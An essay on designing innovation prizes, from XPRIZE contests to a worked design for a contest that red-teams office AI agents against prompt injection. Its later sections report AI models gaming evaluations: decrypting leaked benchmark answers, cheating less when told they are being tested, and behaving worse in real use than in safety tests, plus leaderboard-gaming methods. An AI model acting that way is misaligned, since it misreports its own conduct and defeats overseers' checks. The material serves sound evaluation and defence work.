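XPRIZE cancelled the contest in August 2013, weeks before it was due to start. Peter Diamandis, the foundation's chairman, wrote in HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation* that companies could already sequence a genome for under $5,000 in a few days or less, and that the prize had not driven this progress. XPRIZE had not yet signed final agreements with the teams, so it could return the purse to the donors.

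XPRIZE now says that by 2013 the industry had exceeded the contest's benchmarks, including the one for accuracy. But Fight Aging!'s *Genomics X Prize Cancelled* (2013) quotes a *New Scientist* report from the time saying that sequencing was still some way from one error per million bases. The older account is more convincing because it fits the disagreements found a year earlier, and because Diamandis himself claimed only that companies were moving quickly towards the goals.

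The market had therefore made sequencing faster and cheaper without a prize, but accuracy still lagged. Craig Venter, the geneticist who conceived the contest, called the concentration on speed and cost "an absolute mistake". *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes* (Galasso, Virag and Mitchell, 2017) offers a reason to expect this. In its model, patent races favour early discovery over quality, and a well-designed prize can correct the imbalance.

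XPRIZE could have dropped the speed and cost targets and offered the whole purse for accuracy, using the category prize already in its rules. That might also have failed, because only two teams had registered and $10 million was a small sum to an industry with billions in annual revenue. Still, if a sponsor reviewed its contest every year and moved money away from whatever the market had begun to supply, it would at least be paying for the part the market neglected.

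A deadline can also be too early. The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, offered up to $30 million for landing a robot on the Moon, moving it 500 metres and sending back pictures. XPRIZE extended the deadline several times, but the prize expired unclaimed in March 2018 before any team had launched. During the competition, XPRIZE added payments for testing landing, driving and camera systems on Earth, so some of the money paid for evidence even though no team won.

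Repeated extensions are unfair to any team that cut its testing to meet the original date. The rules could instead allow a single extension for all teams if no entry has passed the safety gate by a stated day. Teams would then know they couldn't win by rushing out an unsafe entry.

### Measuring carbon that nobody can see

XPRIZE Carbon Removal, which ran from 2021 to 2025 with $100 million from the Musk Foundation, put much more money into verification. Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Meet the Judges of XPRIZE Carbon Removal* lists what a winner had to do:

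- remove at least 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year with a working system
- calculate the full cost of removing a million tonnes a year
- give a plan for reaching a billion tonnes a year sustainably.

The 1,000 tonnes had to be net of a team's own emissions. A team that captured 1,200 tonnes but emitted 250 through mining, grinding and trucking would have removed only 950 and failed. Checking this takes a life-cycle analysis, which adds up the emissions from every step.

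XPRIZE's *$100M Prize For Carbon Removal* reports that each team had to obtain its own verification in the first phase. In the final, XPRIZE hired and paid outside contractors to visit the sites, carry out the life-cycle analysis and calculate the cost, so teams couldn't choose lenient contractors. Teams could comment on the contractors' reports before the judges decided, which let them correct mistakes about their systems.

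This division kept verification affordable. If a full verification cost $100,000, checking 20 finalists would cost $2 million, while checking all of the more than 1,300 teams that joined would cost over $130 million, more than the entire purse. But the teams chose the verifiers who provided the first-phase evidence, so a sponsor should either use that evidence only to decide who goes forward or recheck a random sample.

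Some methods are much harder to measure than others. Vaulted Deep, one of the finalists, can weigh organic waste before putting it underground. Mati Carbon, another finalist, spreads crushed basalt on farmland in India, where the rock slowly reacts with carbon dioxide. Nobody can weigh the carbon dioxide removed this way, so the team has to calculate the amount from samples.

A sponsor can reward good measurement by crediting each team with only the low end of its estimate's margin of error. A team that estimates 1,300 tonnes, give or take 30%, would get credit for 910 and miss the target. A team that estimates 1,100, give or take 5%, would get credit for 1,045 and pass. Better sampling would then raise a team's score, just as more crushed rock would. Without such a rule, a team that spends money on sampling has less to spend on the task being measured, as in the ten-unit example of speed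 and testing.

The year-long demonstration also couldn't show that the carbon would stay stored for millennia, so the judges had to rely on arguments from chemistry and geology, much as the judges of a safety case rely on arguments.

### Where a threshold stops and a panel starts

Only four of the 20 finalists passed the threshold of 1,000 net tonnes removed, according to the University of Texas's Jackson School, and those four took the main prizes. Mati Carbon won $50 million, NetZero $15 million, Vaulted Deep $8 million and UNDO Carbon $5 million. Planetary and Project Hajar received $1 million each for coming closest in the ocean and air categories.

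Twelve judges, independent of both XPRIZE and the Musk Foundation, had full discretion over the awards. Their ranking of the teams that passed the threshold made a difference of $45 million between first and fourth place. Discretion was hard to avoid because no simple formula compares rock dust, charcoal and buried waste, and two of the three criteria concerned the future.

XPRIZE (2025) announced that Mati Carbon had excelled on every criterion and praised its rigorous monitoring, so the quality of its evidence may have helped it win. But the announcement gives no scores, and later entrants can't tell from it whether better monitoring is worth $1 million or $20 million to a team. A sponsor that uses a judging panel could publish each criterion's weight before the contest and each finalist's marks afterwards, with a paragraph explaining them.

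Where the task allows it, a fixed test can replace some of this judgement. XPRIZE Wildfire, launched in 2023, includes a contest for autonomous systems that must find and put out a dangerous fire within ten minutes in an area of 1,000 square kilometres. They must also leave decoy fires alone, so a system that attacks every heat source can't win. The number of decoys matters, because a system that wrongly attacks one in five would have a 51% chance of passing a test with three decoys but only a 1% chance with 20. Organisers can present most of those decoys in cheaper trials before the event.

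### Paying in stages

The carbon contest paid out a fifth of its money before the final:

| Stage | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 18 of $250,000 for removal projects and 5 of $100,000 for measurement technology | $5 million |
| Milestones, 2022 | 15 of $1 million | $15 million |
| Final, 2025 | $50 million, $15 million, $8 million, $5 million and two of $1 million | $80 million |

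Staged awards help teams that can't afford a year of testing for only a chance of winning. But early results are a poor guide to who will win. Three of the six teams paid in the final had won milestone awards, according to XPRIZE's contest page, and the winner, Mati Carbon, was not one of those three. XPRIZE sensibly kept the second phase open to new entrants and to teams that had won nothing in the first.

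Some experimental evidence supports concentrating the money instead. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), in *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance*, ran a contest with a large life sciences company, offering either a single prize or the same total shared among the ten best innovations. The single prize produced significantly more novel work without reducing the average amount of work produced, and the effect on novelty was much larger for teams than for individuals.

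That result is about novelty, and a sponsor who wants assurance needs a different prize structure. Testing is often dull, and teams have to pay for it long before the prize is awarded. A reasonable compromise is one large final prize for the best system and smaller, earlier payments for completed test reports. The sponsor should pay for a thorough report even if the system failed the tests, since otherwise teams have a reason to choose easy tests.

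A sponsor can go further and pay teams before they have produced anything, as Amazon did with its $250,000 sponsorships. This opens the contest to people without savings or investors, but the sponsor has to choose teams by their proposals, as with a grant. Some teams may also spend all the money on performance rather than assurance. A voucher that teams can use only at an approved test laboratory would prevent this. The sponsor would pay the laboratory directly and receive a copy of the results.

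The purse is only part of the budget. Murray observed that governments tend to treat prizes as if they cost nothing to run. For the genome contest, XPRIZE raised money for the purse from one donor, for operations from another and for the validation protocol from a third. A sponsor that announces a purse before it has paid for verification may later have to choose between a smaller prize and weaker checks.

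### Test data and the law

In the carbon contest, teams kept their inventions and XPRIZE kept the measurements and scores it collected. This prevented teams from suppressing bad results, but confidentiality agreements covered the competition materials, so the data didn't automatically become public. DARPA published its data from the Cyber Grand Challenge. Before the contractors visit, a sponsor could require each finalist to agree that the verification report will be made public with trade secrets removed.

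American agencies need to settle the legal terms of a contest early. Kay explains that the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, the law behind the growth in federal contests, lets an agency accept prize money from other agencies and from companies, and lets a non-profit run the contest. The agency must report its prize activity each fiscal year. The act also bars judges with a financial interest in an entrant, and prevents the government from taking an interest in an entrant's intellectual property without written consent. The registration form is the natural place to obtain that consent, along with permission to publish test results.

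### Whether prizes work

The evidence that prizes speed up innovation is thin. Rethink Priorities, a research group that reviewed it, found little quantitative work on the question. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that runs prizes, agrees that evidence of their causal effect is still emerging, partly because prizes differ so much that they are hard to compare.

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), one of the best historical studies, examines a century of farm machinery contests run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839. Prizes attracted many more entries, and the quality of patents in the same fields rose. For part of the period, the society chose its prize categories by a fixed rotation, so it is less likely that it was simply rewarding fields where innovation was already increasing. Medals had more effect than money. If that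 still holds, a respected safety award might persuade teams to test more at little cost to the sponsor.

The economic historian Zorina Khan, who surveyed research on inventors and exhibition prizes in Britain, France and the United States, is more sceptical. She concluded that systems in which officials or committees choose whom to reward had several disadvantages in design and practice. The photography pioneer Louis Daguerre, for example, lobbied the French government for support instead of taking out a French patent. A modern contest with published thresholds leaves less room for lobbying than a reward negotiated afterwards, but giving a panel full discretion brings back some of the risk of lobbying.

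The research on the car contest shows how a large prize works internally, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether efficient cars arrived any sooner. A third of the teams were new, which suggests that the prize drew in extra effort. XPRIZE likewise says that half of the carbon teams formed specifically to compete, but that doesn't establish what their members would have done otherwise.

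These studies mostly concern entry, effort, patents and novelty, so they give little guidance on whether paying for evidence makes the winning systems safer. A government that runs dozens of small contests a year could find out by paying for independent testing of the finalists in a randomly chosen half of them, then comparing how many faults users report in the winners of each group over the next two years.

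## Building and stress-testing a set of rules: a worked design

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI agent to do office work such as answering email, booking rooms and paying invoices. A prompt injection could make the agent leak a file or pay a stranger, so the ministry holds a contest in a simulated office, where agents do ordinary tasks while a red team tries to misdirect them. The contest and all its figures are invented for illustration.

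Each entrant gets two scores between 0 and 1. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks it completes correctly, and resistance is the share of attacks that fail. The rules have to specify how many tries make up one attack, because an agent that withstands one try may not withstand several. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attack success rates approached 100% for most models within ten tries. Here, one attack is up to ten tries by one tester to misdirect an agent on one task.

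The rules also have to define a successful attack. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, most attacks counted only if the agent's final message to the user also concealed them. The ministry counts every harmful action, because a payment to a thief does damage even if the agent tells the user about it.

### Three rules and four entrants

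We assume for now that the organisers know each entrant's true marks for resistance and usefulness. They could rank entrants by the average of the two marks or by their product. They could also require a resistance of at least 0.95 and a usefulness of at least 0.50, then use usefulness to rank the entrants who pass.

| Entrant | Usefulness | Resistance | Average | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
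| Refuser | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0 | Fails on usefulness |
| Reckless expert | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.570 | Fails on resistance |
| Middling | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.840 | 0.704 | Fails on resistance |
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.840 | 0.686 | Wins |

With the average, a one-point gain in usefulness always makes up for a one-point loss in resistance. The middling and careful agents tie, so a tiny measurement error would decide the prize, and the refuser gets 0.50 for doing nothing.

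Multiplying the two scores means that an agent needs some of both qualities, and that percentage differences in each score determine the ranking. The careful agent is 12.5% less useful than the middling one but only 11.4% more resistant, so it loses. It does so even though it lets through 2 attacks in 100 instead of 12, preventing five-sixths of the damage the middling agent would allow.

A gate expresses the view that above some level of risk, no amount of usefulness is enough. The usefulness minimum keeps out the refuser.

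To choose between these views, the ministry can estimate what a failure costs. If a completed task is worth *v*, a share *a* of tasks come under attack and each successful attack costs *L*, an agent's average value per task is roughly

*vU* − *aL*(1 − *R*)

where *U* is usefulness and *R* is resistance. Suppose a task is worth $5 and one task in 1,000 comes under attack.

| Cost of a successful attack | Best choice |
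|---|---|
| Under about $2,700 | Reckless expert |
| $2,700 to $5,000 | Middling |
| $5,000 to $175,000 | Careful |
| Over $175,000 | No agent at all |

The average gives the same ranking as this formula when a successful attack costs exactly $5,000. A sponsor that uses the average is therefore assuming that cost of failure, probably without noticing.

The ministry could score entrants with the formula directly, but it would have to know how often attacks will happen. That rate isn't fixed, because criminals attack more often where they succeed. A gate doesn't depend on the attack rate, which is a good reason to prefer one when failures are serious.

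Gates have a weakness too, because they can reject a strong entrant that narrowly misses. The ministry can see this by trying its rules on a fifth agent with marks of 0.95 and 0.94, which just misses the gate but beats all the others on both the average and the product. By the money formula, it is also better than the careful agent unless a successful attack costs more than about $31,000. If the ministry would regret rejecting this agent, the gate is too high. But a payment to a thief or a leak of patient records could easily cost more than $31,000, so the ministry keeps the gate at 0.95.

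### How many attacks to budget

In practice, the organisers see only a count of failures. If an agent fails *k* attacks out of *n*, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would happen one time in twenty:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

With no failures, this gives the rule of three. An agent that fails 2 of 100 attacks has a limit of 6.2%, so the organisers can't rule out a failure rate above 5%. An agent that fails 4 of 200 has the same observed failure rate of 2%, but its limit is 4.5%, so it passes.

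The rules should name the formula as well as the confidence level. Many statistics programs report a two-sided 95% interval, and for 4 failures in 200 its upper end is 5.04%, which would eliminate the same agent.

A small test also turns away good entrants:

| Attacks per finalist | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 2% | Chance of passing if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
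| 100 | 1 | 40% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 4 | 63% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 8 | 85% | 3.4% |
| 400 | 12 | 94% | 3.6% |

With 100 attacks, the careful agent would fail more often than it passed. About 300 is a reasonable budget, provided the attacks are independent.

They won't be fully independent, because one tester tends to reuse the same ideas. In Gray Swan's contest, a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, and some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If each tester makes *m* attacks on an agent, and the results of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* attacks provide about as much information as

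*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 attacks by ten testers are worth only about 77, while 300 attacks by 60 testers are worth about 214. To get the equivalent of 300, the ministry could hire 84 testers to make five attacks each on every finalist, or 420 attacks per finalist. It would then allow 11 failures, roughly the same proportion as 8 in 300. If an attack takes an hour and a tester costs $100 an hour, testing eight finalists costs $336,000.

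Usefulness takes less work to measure because a program can check most office tasks. With 300 tasks, a score of 0.70 has a margin of error of about ±0.05. The rules could split the prize among agents that pass the gate with usefulness scores too close to rank.

### What a leaderboard gives away

Many contests accept repeated submissions and show the scores on a public leaderboard, but each score reveals a little about the hidden test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests in which entrants predict hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a simulation with 1,000 hidden answers in which the attack raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. An entry built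 this way would do no better than chance on new questions.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the scores it shows. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and a team's best score is 0.80. If its next entry scores 0.83, the board still shows 0.80. If the following entry scores 0.87, the board shows 0.85. An attacker therefore learns nothing from most random guesses. The possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions on an ordinary leaderboard, but more slowly than the logarithm of that number on the Ladder.

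Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, and the rankings changed little. This suggests that the Ladder wouldn't disrupt an honest contest, but it is weak evidence that the Ladder protects against overfitting, because the contest had little to begin with. They also offer a version that sets its own margin, but Zheng beat it by swapping two answers at a time, so a fixed margin is safer.

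The Ladder needs a much larger test. Zheng's rule of thumb is that scores accurate to 0.1 need about 1,000 test items, and scores accurate to 0.01 need a million. With 300 attacks, the board could show resistance only in steps of about 0.15, too coarse to separate the middling agent from the careful one. The ministry would do better to publish a practice set that teams can use as often as they like, and to run the secret final attacks once. But it would have to pay for a second set of tasks, and teams would get less guidance on how they stand.

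### Extra accounts and private trials

The Ladder tracks each account separately, so a team can get around it with extra accounts. Zheng calculates that the possible error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts double it. A team that opens a new account for every submission learns as much as it would from an ordinary leaderboard.

Extra accounts also help a team get through the gate. With 300 attacks, an agent with a true failure rate of 5% has a 3.4% chance of passing. If its builders enter ten copies under different names, the chance that at least one passes is about 29%. The ministry can check legal identities, ask teams to declare shared staff and funding, and accept one entry per organisation. These measures take staff time and shut out people who want to stay anonymous, and they won't catch a team that enters through friends.

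The organisers of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, openly let developers do something similar. Developers could test several unreleased versions in private and publish only the score of the version they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers, several of whom work for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, also entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

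Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. They were, but a developer who picks the best of several noisy scores still benefits from the noise. The size of the gain is less clear. Arena estimates about 11 points after 50 private tests, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The critics' simulations show larger gains, but these depend on an assumption about how much the versions differ. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another.

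Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private versions but marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release. Fresh votes remove the luck from a score, but a developer can still choose the version that best suits the leaderboard's voters.

In the ministry's contest, a team that ran ten identical copies of the careful agent through 300 tasks each and reported only the best score would gain about 4 points of usefulness out of 100. The rules can prevent this by requiring each team to name one version before the final, and the ministry can publish that version's result even if the team withdraws. Some companies will stay away because they don't want to risk a public failure. Retesting the winner on fresh attacks adds further protection and costs $42,000.

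### Leaked and familiar tasks

An agent with web access may find leaked answers during a test, even if no developer trains on them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of finding obscure facts online. In some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Anthropic later improved its checks and flagged 11 more suspect solutions from the multi-agent version. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

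The ministry can keep its simulated office off the internet and write the final tasks after entries close. It can also put a unique string of characters in every file, so that developers can filter the files out of training data and organisers can search for copies. Writing new tasks each year costs money and makes scores harder to compare across years. Entrants would also have to run their agents on the ministry's computers, which rules out models available only over the internet.

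Even when a contest uses new tasks, teams can train on similar ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which researchers increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that the result doesn't apply to its live leaderboard because the test has 500 fixed questions and an automatic judge, but the warning still applies to contests with a fixed set of tasks.

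A partial remedy is to set a fifth of the final tasks in an unfamiliar workplace, such as a port authority, and report those results separately, though the ministry would then learn less about its own office.

### Agents that recognise the test

AI models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models studied internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. This matters to a sponsor if it changes how agents behave.

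In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence made little difference for the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the findings very tentative.

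Models don't always look safer when they recognize a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was in a test didn't significantly change its performance, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted performance in opposite directions.

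A sponsor therefore can't correct for recognition by subtracting a few points. Developers' reports don't always help either. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated reviewers linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The report gives little indication of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

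One remedy is to make the test resemble real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that starts from real conversations with identifying details removed. The ministry could build its tasks from old emails and invoices in the same way, but it would have to pay people to remove private details and check that none remain. Public material is cheaper. OpenAI tried about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, but cautions that older conversations may not reveal failures that occur in current use.

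The ministry can also measure how recognizing a test affects an agent's behavior. It could repeat 100 attacks on each finalist, telling the agent the test's true purpose in half of them and a false one in the other half. This would cost $80,000 for eight finalists. The sample would be large enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 20%, but too small to detect a rise from 2% to 5%.

Neither remedy fully deals with a team that builds an agent to behave better in tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The rules should ban this, and the ministry should watch the winner in supervised real use before paying the full prize. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring in use and audits by people trying to expose bad behaviour. Supervised use delays the result by months and needs staff who can step in.

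### A checklist for the sponsor

1. Write down the claim to publish about the winner, including the attackers' skill, their access and the number of tries.
2. Estimate the cost of a failure, then set the gate and the usefulness minimum. If agents can also report suspected attacks, use the break-even formula to set the charge for false alarms.
3. Calculate how invented entrants would score, including one that refuses everything and one that just misses the gate. Change the rules if the wrong one wins.
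4. Set aside money for the final attacks, the judges, appeals and a retest of the winner before announcing the purse.
5. Publish the rules, the statistical formula and a practice set. Check identities and accept one entry per organisation.
6. Hold a dry run whose results don't count. Gray Swan began with a trial wave of four scenarios and left it out of its results. Include an agent that refuses everything, one with no defences and one with a planted weakness, and have people recheck a sample of the automatic verdicts. Make any last changes to the rules now.
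7. Freeze the entries, then write the final tasks. Hide the agents' names from the testers and vary the order in which each tester attacks them.
8. Run the final once and keep complete logs. Decide beforehand what happens if an agent crashes, for example one restart, with any later crash counting as an unfinished task.
9. Give each team the logs of its failures and two weeks to appeal to people who took no part in the scoring. With a limit of 11 failures, one reversed verdict can decide who passes. Let testers appeal as well, because otherwise the panel will correct only the mistakes that hurt entrants. Publish each ruling with its reasons.
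10. Publish the failures of every finalist, including any that withdrew, with the number of attacks, the upper limit on the failure rate and the severity of the harm. Hold back the details of attacks that still work. Gray Swan released its testing software and 95 attacks that had not worked on any closed model, and shared the rest only with the developers concerned and two government institutes.
11. Pay part of the prize at once and the rest after six months of supervised use, provided the agent's record there is consistent with the published claim.
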